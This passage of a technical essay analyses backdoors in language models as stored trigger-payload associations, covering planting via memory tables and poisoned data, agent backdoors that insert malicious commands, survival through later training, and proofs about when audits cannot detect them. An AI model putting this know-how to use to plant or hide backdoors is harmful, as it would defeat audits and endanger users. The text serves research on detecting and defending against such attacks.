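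In another version, they froze every entry in the table and trained only the weights that read it. The attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time. This was possible because the trigger's rows already held some vector e, and changing W_o changes what that vector adds to the residual stream. They did the same with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing 0.019% of the model's parameters and none of the table. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of those from another. Without it, the figures were 0.9% and 0%.

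An audit that checked only the table's entries would have passed these models. Fogel and colleagues conclude that verifying the table alone is insufficient. More broadly, I think an entry's meaning depends on the weights that read it.

In the frozen-table version, the association has moved one step downstream, into W_o. This is a matrix memory like the ones in ordinary MLPs, with the retrieved row as its key and the payload as its value. An auditor who studied the weights that read the table, instead of the table itself, would face the same problem in a much smaller set of weights.

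Fogel and colleagues' own defence compares all the memory weights with a signed list from the publisher. It detects tampering after release, but not a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed the list.

### How many examples it takes

Most backdoors in the literature come from training data. An attacker adds documents that pair the trigger with the payload, and the model learns this association like any other. People used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

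In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

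This is less surprising if backdoors are stored associations. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, more clean text adds no examples that contradict the association. Clean text can still weaken the association through overlapping keys, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly eroded a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theoretical reason why poisoning a small fraction of the training data can be enough to create a backdoor. They exactly solved a very simple model, a single neuron that responds to the square of its input along one direction. If the neuron cannot adapt its direction to the data, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned fraction of one class of the training data. If it can adapt, it turns towards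 the trigger and becomes a dedicated detector, and the strength needed grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times.

The theory doesn't fully explain the result of Souly and colleagues, because for a trigger of fixed strength the theory still requires a fixed fraction of the data, not a fixed number of documents.

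The threshold is not always 250. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that about 23 poisoned examples were enough when fine-tuning a small add-on to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer with 7 billion. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher threshold for agents, which are models that act by running commands. Its backdoor added a malicious command once the system date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, models never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but they often did with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

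Clean examples in these runs instead kept the trigger specific. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the payload on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Without enough examples of when the payload should not appear, the model associates it with too broad a range of inputs, and the backdoor becomes easy to notice.

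### What later training does to a backdoor

Some backdoors can survive the training that developers do after pretraining to make a model helpful and safe. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), summarizes it as showing that backdoors can persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may even teach a model to recognize the backdoor's trigger better.

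The matrix memory suggests why. A training step on an example with key k changes the matrix W by an amount proportional to gkᵀ, where g is the correction to the output. The effect on what the trigger's key returns is proportional to

(gkᵀ)k(trigger) = g(k · k(trigger))

If the two keys are orthogonal, this is zero, and the training step doesn't change the payload. If they overlap, the step can weaken or strengthen the payload, depending on g. This is only a rough guide because real networks have many layers that change together. But it fits the mixed results of 2026 better than a rule that backdoors always survive or always disappear.

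Bouger and colleagues planted backdoors of eight kinds in six models and then trained the models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. The backdoors stayed intact. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained for longer, on clean programming tasks similar to those in which the trigger appeared. This did much more damage:

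| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The percentages are attack success rates on 100 triggered inputs. Fine-tuning caused most of the drop, and reinforcement learning barely changed the remaining rate. A 7% success rate is still a problem if an attacker can try repeatedly.

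Ordinary training seems to have fully disabled a backdoor in one study, but it strengthened backdoors in another. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with models that showed the payload on at most 0.2% of inputs. The payload helped the models get correct answers, so clean reinforcement learning rewarded it, and its rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of input used in training. The rate did not rise when the backdoor was planted more weakly.

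How poisoned documents present an association also affects how often the payload appears after clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared sample conversations in which the payload followed the trigger against ordinary prose describing the link as a fact. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put each model through a full course of clean training. For the 4-billion-parameter model and a trigger based on file paths, the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the prose descriptions and 3.2% with the sample conversations. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and zero. At a much lower dose of 2,500 documents, a single run with the rare string left an effect on 1.4% of prompts.

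Hu and colleagues suggest that the stated version gives the model a belief that later training never corrects. If so, the more durable backdoor is also the one that most resembles ordinary factual knowledge, which an algorithm-level audit does not examine.

Later training can also change the value and leave the key in place. Huang and colleagues took models with an unknown backdoor, added a second one that they controlled, and then trained the second one away. Adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first survived in whole or part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original payload never survived intact. We would expect this if similar keys overwrite each other, but triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase in these experiments,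 which may explain part of the effect.

Training away the second backdoor removed nearly all the surviving payloads. But models trained to acknowledge the second trigger and then refuse still recognized it every time, so a model that no longer shows a payload may still recognize the trigger.

### How much of a trigger is lookup

So far the triggers have mostly been particular words or strings. Researchers have also built triggers from sentence structure, writing style, the language of a request and, as Pallakonda and colleagues note, news headlines from after the model's training data ends. No list of strings covers these conditions, so the model has to work out whether the condition holds before it can look up the payload.

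| Type of trigger | What the model has to compute | How much is lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token sequence in an explicit memory table | Nothing beyond a fixed hash to find the rows | Nearly all |
| Fixed word or phrase | Joining tokens into words and checking that the words are present | Nearly all |
| Family of strings, such as file paths containing one company's name | Finding the shared part in new surroundings | Most |
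| Date or number | Reading the value, and comparing it if the trigger covers a range | Most for a single value, less for a range |
| Language, register or style | A property of the text as a whole | Mainly the link to the payload |
| Sentence structure | The grammatical pattern | Mainly the link to the payload |
| Meaning, such as news from after the training data ends | What the text describes and how it relates to what the model has stored | Mainly the link to the payload |

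The type of trigger doesn't show what a model has learned. Hu and colleagues tested file paths and found that the payload appeared about as often for paths absent from the poisoned documents (92.0%) as for paths in them (92.2%), so the model had learned the shared pattern rather than a list of paths. For the date trigger, Pallakonda and colleagues compared one chosen year with earlier years. A model could pass that test by recalling the chosen year, without comparing dates.

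The description lengths used earlier to define a lookup table give a rough measure of the difference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying an arbitrary nine-token phrase takes up to 9 × log₂50,000, or about 140 bits. If the trigger is instead any request in French, the backdoor only has to pick out a feature the model already computes, the language of its input. Picking one feature out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

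An auditor could, in principle, check what each of 100,000 features affects, but could not check 2^140 phrases. A feature for French would look innocent by itself, since representing French is useful for ordinary tasks, but its effect on something unrelated, such as whether an agent deletes a file, would be suspicious. An algorithm-level audit is at least suited to finding such a link, unless someone has deliberately disguised the computation.

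The advantage shrinks quickly when a trigger combines conditions. There are about 5 billion pairs among 100,000 features, and current methods don't produce a complete list of features. Triggers with several conditions may also be harder to plant. Huang and colleagues installed single-condition triggers based on language or formal register with success rates near 100%. But Hu and colleagues leave open whether triggers that require several conditions would survive later training as well as fixed strings do.

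## Whether a harmful entry can be undetectable in principle

The obstacles so far have been practical, such as the number of possible triggers and the size of the test text. But even an auditor with unlimited time and full access to the weights could fail if nothing distinguishes a planted entry from an ordinary one. Theorists have worked out several cases where this happens and some where it can't.

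### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn the question into a game. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. The functions in the game answer only yes or no. Both players know which class of functions F is allowed, for example all tables with 1,000 entries or all neural networks of a certain shape. The game has four steps:

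1. The attacker picks an original function f from F, and a distribution D that sets how often each input comes up.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, by drawing a random input from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It has to give a different answer from f at x*, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of the inputs that D produces.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the complete function, can draw further examples from D, and has to say whether the input is a trigger.

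The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender wins if they answer correctly or if the attacker had no legal move in step 3. A defender who guesses wins at least half the time.

The defender judges one input at a time, as a monitor would while a model is running. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that judging a whole model without a particular input can be infeasible.

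The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree on a few inputs and call either one the original. Attackers must also commit to the original function f before they see the trigger x*. If they knew x* first, they could choose as f a function that answers yes only to x*, and as the backdoored version a function that answers yes only to some other random input. The attack would then consist of removing a backdoor. In both cases, the defender would see a function that answers yes to one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and couldn't tell whether the function was the original or the backdoored version.

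Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the game is kinder to the defender than reality is.

### The theorem

The outcome depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which F contains every possible pattern of yes/no answers. For tables with 1,000 arbitrary entries it is 1,000, because each of the 2^1,000 patterns has its own table. For threshold rules such as "yes for every number from t upwards", it is 1, because t can be chosen to give either answer on any single number, but no choice of t gives yes for 3 and no for 7.

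Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can have is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

Confidence here is the defender's probability of winning against the strongest attacker, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The paper also gives explicit bounds. If the VC dimension is d, no defender can guarantee confidence above max(1/2, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε), and some defender achieves at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε). The defence works well if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but may do no better than guessing once ε is a few times 1/d.

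### A table and a threshold rule

Suppose a table records whether each of 1,000 athletes plays basketball. Every athlete comes up equally often, and the defender knows nothing about sport, so all 2^1,000 tables are equally likely. The attacker flips one random entry, so ε = 1/1,000.

Flipping an entry in an arbitrary table produces another arbitrary table. For any entry the defender asks about, exactly one original table would have become the present one if that entry were flipped, and that original was exactly as likely as the present table. The defender therefore wins 50% of the time. Unlimited computation doesn't help, and neither does reading all 1,000 entries, so unsealing the lookup and reading it isn't enough to solve the problem.

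An auditor who knows some basketball would do better, because they would notice an entry that marks LeBron James as a non-player. But this relies on knowledge from outside the table, and no outside fact determines what a model should do after an arbitrary nine-token phrase. A real auditor might also recognize a harmful value by its meaning, whereas in the game yes and no are equally harmless. That is an advantage, although the frozen-table version of BadEngram shows that an entry can keep its old value and still produce a harmful result.

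Now take a threshold rule on the numbers 1 to 1,000, with the threshold at 600. The attacker again may change only one answer. The only options are to change the answer at 600 by moving the threshold to 601, or the answer at 599 by moving it to 599. To change the answer at 200, the attacker would have to move the threshold down to 200 and change 400 answers, which the defender would notice after checking a few examples.

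A random trigger falls on 599 or 600 only 0.2% of the time, so a defender who flags an input only when it is right next to the threshold wins at least 99.9% of games. The attacker changed one input in a thousand in both examples, but the change is easier to detect in the threshold rule because each answer constrains the others. In the table, the other 999 entries carry no information about the changed one.

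### Rare triggers and large networks

The theorem's confidence can be high even when the defender can't detect changes to rare entries. Suppose 999 of the table's entries each come up once in a billion inputs, and the remaining entry accounts for everything else. The attacker may change one rare entry, so ε is one in a billion, and the best defender wins about 99.99995% of games. Nearly all of those wins come from judging the common entry, which the attacker isn't allowed to change. When the defender has to judge a rare entry, it is as likely to come from the original table as from an altered one, so they can only guess, and attackers who choose their own triggers will choose rare ones.

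ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension d of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with 8 billion parameters, the explicit bound guarantees 99% confidence only if the fraction ε of inputs that the backdoor changes is below about one in 12 trillion (8 × 10⁻¹⁴). If the backdoor changes one input in a billion, dε is 8, and the defender can do no better than guess against the strongest attacker. These figures are very pessimistic, because the strongest attacker may use any function the network could represent, even one that no training run would produce. ARC notes that learning tends to outperform such bounds in practice.

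ARC also argues that ε is probably small enough when unwanted behaviour arises during ordinary training. If it were larger, training would often trigger the behaviour and remove it. This is plausible for behaviour that arises by accident, but it doesn't apply to a planted backdoor, because the poisoned examples reward the unwanted behaviour.

### Defence by voting

In the defence behind the theorem, the defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered. They collect random inputs, record the suspect function's answers and train a fresh function on this data. They repeat this with new samples and take the majority answer of the fresh functions on the input in question. If it differs from the suspect function's answer, they flag the input.

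The samples must be small enough to usually miss the backdoor but large enough to learn from. With about 1/(5ε) examples, each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing any input whose answer changed, and voting makes the occasional contaminated sample harmless. A learning method from the 1990s keeps each vote's error rate at or below d/m, where m is one more than the sample size. For example, if d is 10 and ε is one in a million, the defender uses samples of about 200,000 examples. Each fresh function is then wrong at most 0.005% of the time if its sample misses the backdoor, and the defender's overall confidence is at least 99.985%.

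Voting fails on the table of athletes because a fresh function can only guess an entry it hasn't seen. Voting would probably have a related problem with a language model that stores many rare facts, because fresh models trained on a limited sample of its answers couldn't reliably predict which sport an obscure athlete plays. The vote would then flag harmless rare facts along with triggers.

The exact method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an ordinary learning algorithm can replace it whenever F is efficiently learnable. They also describe an alternative in which the defender samples one function from those close to the suspect one and compares the two functions' answers. This gives nearly the same guarantee, and they hope approximations of it will take less computation.

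### Defence by inspecting the mechanism

Sometimes the defender doesn't need learning and can instead look at how the function reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, where a series of yes/no questions leads to a leaf containing the answer. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. The defender calculates the share of all inputs that reach the same leaf as the input in question, and flags that input if the share is at most 1 in 100,000.

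This rarely raises a false alarm, because 1,000 such leaves together cover at most 1% of inputs. It also catches at least 99% of triggers if the attacker changed the tree's output on fewer than one input in 10 billion. This is because the original and altered trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. For uniform inputs, the share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares, so if the original leaf was common, the altered one has to be extremely rare.

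The equivalent for a language model would be a monitor that flags any input that activates a rarely used key. It would raise far more false alarms than the tree does, because a model may store millions of harmless associations that are rarely activated.

Rare activity can also be invisible in the individual parts. Thomas Read, whose example appears in the same paper, found a formula built from AND and OR gates with a backdoor at a single input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible pattern of incoming values at least one time in eight, so no pattern at any gate is rare. A part that is almost never active appears only after the defender rewrites the formula in a simpler, equivalent form. An algorithm-level audit that checks components one at a time could miss such a backdoor even outside the lookup.

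Some functions also have no fast defence. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a Boolean circuit's answer at one input and scramble the circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance at detecting the change, even when given the trigger. Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. ARC considers it very unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. In the theorem, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, which suggests that records of how a model was produced may help when its weights alone are not enough.

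### Backdoors that leave no trace in the weights

Auditors usually have a model but no suspicious input, and they want to know whether the model contains a backdoor at all. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results on this question, both of which assume that certain problems in cryptography or related fields are hard to solve.

The first applies to any classifier, but only against auditors who can query the model and cannot see its weights. An attacker can add a backdoor such that no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the added machinery is easy to find by inspecting the weights.

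The other result covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. But the proof works only for very simple networks that rely mainly on a layer of random features or random weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, explain why it doesn't extend easily to pretrained models. The proof defines "normal" by the known distribution that the random weights come from, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained model's weights.

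Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. For some deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computation can hardly distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could have. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of around 0.1.

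Even with unlimited computation, an auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had planted a trigger. Exhaustive search would find a planted trigger, but honestly trained networks of this type contain similar ones by accident. Nobody can find those accidental triggers efficiently, so the attacker's only advantage is already knowing one.

The backdoor in this theorem lets the attacker change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same. This could help someone get a forged image past a filter, for example, but unlike the backdoors in the previous section, it isn't a stored link from a phrase to a payload.

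The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random compressing matrix that training never changes.
- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by too much, which rules out further compression.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

A language model fails at least the first condition, because training adjusts its token vectors and everything after them. The paper's experiment used a small network for pictures of clothing, whose first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For those sizes √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the guarantee is weak. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for future work.

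Attempts to show that backdoors can be undetectable in realistic models have produced weaker results. Eggen and colleagues put backdoors into two standard types of image classifier, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoors without ruining the model. They conjecture that detection is intractable but do not prove it. Choudhary and colleagues have a proof for pretrained image classifiers, but, as Eggen and colleagues point out, it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with added random noise, rather than the original.

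Two designs from 2024 do concern language models. The one by Kalavasis and colleagues uses the same kind of scrambling as the circuit theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical, and it requires even clean models to contain scrambled circuits. The one by Draguns and colleagues writes cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights so that no efficient search can elicit the payload. It does not make the weights indistinguishable from a clean model's, so an auditor might notice something strange without being able to trigger the payload.

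The theorems rule out a method that detects backdoors in every network, but they don't show that a backdoor in a trained language model can be undetectable. The result also makes it unwise to treat a clean inspection as proof that a model has no backdoor when its supplier is the suspect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling the training process instead. For example, a client could supply the random numbers for training and require evidence that the supplier used them.

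### A limit on what poisoned data can hide

In all of these theorems, the attacker has some control over the weights, the function or the random numbers. Someone who can only add documents to a training set has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this weaker attacker can't install a trigger rule that is both easy to plant and hard to learn.

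The result covers backdoors in which information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples, which mark the examples that come with the payload. Suppose the attacker trains a model on labelled examples, and the finished model shows the payload on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else. Running the model on an input and checking for the payload is then an accurate test of whether the input is a trigger, so the attacker's training has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and get an equally accurate classifier. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training can't install it. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read any key the model needs in its input, and a key stored in the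 weights must have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One trigger rule was easy to learn and checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. The other rule, which was hard to learn, multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, took the remainder after division by 1,024, and checked whether that was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed reply to triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

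| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

The ranges cover the four models after training with 10,000 triggers, and chance is 50%. With 10 triggers, both sides were close to chance on the easy rule as well, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew.

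A second experiment used triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed almost the same number of examples at every level of difficulty. They also performed similarly on three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

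The last column of the table above matters most for stored associations. On the hard rule, the attacker's models failed to learn anything that worked on new inputs, yet they got 82–87% of their training examples right because they had memorized a large set of arbitrary entries. Kaneko reasonably counts this as a failed installation, since the aim was a rule that produces new triggers. But it would be enough for an attacker who needs only one memorized phrase to work. A defender who doesn't have that phrase can't infer it from the other entries, just as in the table of athletes.

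The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. If the trigger is a single fixed phrase, a few examples would almost be enough to identify it, so the hard part is getting the first one. Kaneko states that access to the weights doesn't supply representative examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare. In practice, the examples might come from attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from an investigation after something has gone wrong.

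Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples by running an automated trigger search on the backdoored model. For triggers made of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs failed when the trigger had nine strings, and most failed when it had ten. The search targeted a known reply, which an auditor facing an unknown payload couldn't do.

Access to the training data might also help. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that a learner who knows the family of possible triggers can, with enough data, either train a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. The proof assumes that the relevant VC dimension is finite and that the learner can find the function that makes the fewest errors on the training set when any of the possible triggers may be present. For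 a language model, the family of triggers would have to include arbitrary phrases, styles and topics, so nobody could complete that search.

The table below groups the results by who sets the weights and what the auditor has access to. None of the results covers an auditor who has only the weights of an ordinary language model.

| Who writes the weights | What the auditor holds | What follows | Result |
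|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker who may choose any function in a class, for a random trigger | The function, one suspicious input and unlimited computation | Detection works if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, but is no better than chance for one changed entry in an arbitrary table | Christiano and colleagues |
| An attacker who may choose any Boolean circuit of reasonable size | The circuit, one suspicious input and limited computation | Detection is barely better than chance, under cryptographic assumptions | Christiano and colleagues |
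| An attacker who adds a component to any classifier | Queries only, with limited computation | The auditor can't find an input on which the backdoor changes the answer, under cryptographic assumptions | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| An attacker who controls the random numbers used to train certain simple networks | All weights and training data, with limited computation | The auditor can't tell the model from an honest one, under hardness assumptions | Goldwasser and colleagues |
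| An attacker who chooses the frozen first layer of certain deep networks | All weights and unlimited computation | The auditor can hardly tell the model from an honest one | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| A training procedure, on examples that the attacker labels | All weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The auditor can learn the trigger rule about as well as the model did | Kaneko |
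| A training procedure, on data that the attacker has partly corrupted | The training data and the family of possible triggers | With enough data, the auditor can train a resistant classifier or reject the data | *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* |

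## Listing everything a model has stored

An auditor who doesn't assume the lookup table is safe could try to list everything in it, without having to name each item in advance. This would be the most direct route to enumerative safety for stored associations, since a complete list would include any planted trigger and its payload. But the table is enormous, and nobody has a way to reach every entry.

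### How much fits in a model

Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits. Specifying which of 200 equally likely cities someone was born in, for example, takes log₂200, or about 7.6 bits, however the model stores the fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, plus a place of work that followed from the employer. Together with a random pronoun, this comes to about 48 bits per person. The model's loss then shows how much of this it has learned:

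bits learned about one person's attributes = log₂S − L / ln 2

S is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and L is the total loss on the attributes in nats. The score ranges from zero for a model that has learned only which values are possible (L = ln S) to all 48 bits for one that predicts every attribute with certainty (L = 0). Adding a similar term for the names and dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

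Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeats the measurement with weights trained at very low precision. In some of its runs, capacity collapsed and then fluctuated between low and partial levels.

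Models without MLP layers also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, so a list of what the MLP layers store could be incomplete.

These figures describe how much a model can store, but it may store much less in ordinary training. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

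Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). They measure memorization by how much a trained model helps compress the data. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to write down. If the same sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using the trained model, the model must hold the other 604. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

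Research from 2026 mostly confirms this range. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly. Counting every parameter, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes. The width the transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but the table of token vectors also grew with the number of facts. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the network apart from the token vectors had 4,617 parameters. Storing all the facts in those parameters would take about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the token vectors.

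LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share as separate files, have a similar capacity. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that adapters store 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. On a small test model, adapters on the MLPs stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers. One adapter with 550,000 parameters, trained on a model with half a billion, stored about 1.4 million bits.

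Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in the training data for a task. Training on the example answers stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning on the same task stored none, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance and so never received a reward for it. Models therefore store arbitrary associations much more easily from examples than from rewards.

Newer models don't seem to store arbitrary facts more compactly than older ones, although better training lets a small model match the reasoning of an older, larger one. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, scored open-weight models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum was founded. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and at a given size it did not measurably improve over time. An auditor would therefore have more stored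 facts to list as models grow.

### One entry among millions

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits. Suppose a backdoor consists of a trigger of 4 arbitrary tokens and a payload of 20. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes log₂50,000, or 15.6 bits, so the backdoor takes

(4 + 20) × 15.6 ≈ 375 bits

Rounded up to 400 bits, the backdoor takes up about one part in 40 million of the model's capacity. If the payload only has to select an existing feature, which takes about 17 bits, the whole backdoor fits in about 80 bits.

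Capacity measurements are far too coarse for an auditor to find a 400-bit backdoor by subtracting the known facts from the total and investigating what is left. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the difference between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter is 1.2 billion bits, enough for 3 million such backdoors.

Testing every possible key is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, strings of four tokens. At a billion strings per second, testing them all would take about 200 years, and each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000. The auditor would also need to test each string in a context where the backdoor works and recognize the payload whenever it appeared.

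### Reading the table off the weights

The auditor would not need to guess the keys if they could be read from the weights. Whether this is possible depends on how a layer arranges its facts. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues calculate the weights of fact-storing MLPs instead of training them, and their constructions include both a readable and an unreadable arrangement.

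They use gated MLPs, a common type in current models, which transform the input in two ways and multiply the results entry by entry. In their simplest example, each key is a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The value to store for that key is a single number, h(i, j). The MLP computes

output = sum of the entries of ReLU(x) ⊙ (Ax)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix A has zeros on its diagonal and −h(i, j) in row i, column j.

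For the key (1, −1, 0), i is 1 and j is 2. ReLU turns the key into (1, 0, 0), so only the first entry of Ax contributes to the output. That entry is 0 × 1 + (−h(1, 2)) × (−1) = h(1, 2), which is the stored value. Each fact has its own number in A, so anyone can read the whole table from the matrix, but a planted entry would still be one arbitrary number among many.

Keys in a language model don't have this form. For general keys, Dugan and colleagues fill the gating matrix with random numbers and find A by solving a system of linear equations, one per fact. Changing any one fact can then change every weight. An auditor could know exactly how the layer was built and still need a key to find out what it returns. The layer also produces an output for every possible vector, so nothing in the weights marks which vectors are stored keys.

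The unreadable version is also compact. The output only has to favour the right value over the others, so a short code is enough, and its length grows with the logarithm of the number of values. If the value vectors are well spread out, the number of parameters is within a constant factor of the minimum set by the counting argument for lookup tables.

Neurons for famous entities in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that trained layers may be easier to read than this, but researchers found those neurons by starting with the entities' names.

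### Asking a model for everything it knows

Another approach is to let the model's own answers supply the names. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, developed a method called GPTKB, which crawls a model's knowledge much as a search engine crawls the web:

1. Choose a seed entity. They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents long before the web.
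2. Ask the model for facts about it in the form of triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
3. Ask the model which objects are named entities, such as MIT, and which are just values, such as dates.
4. Add each new entity to a queue and ask for facts about it in turn.
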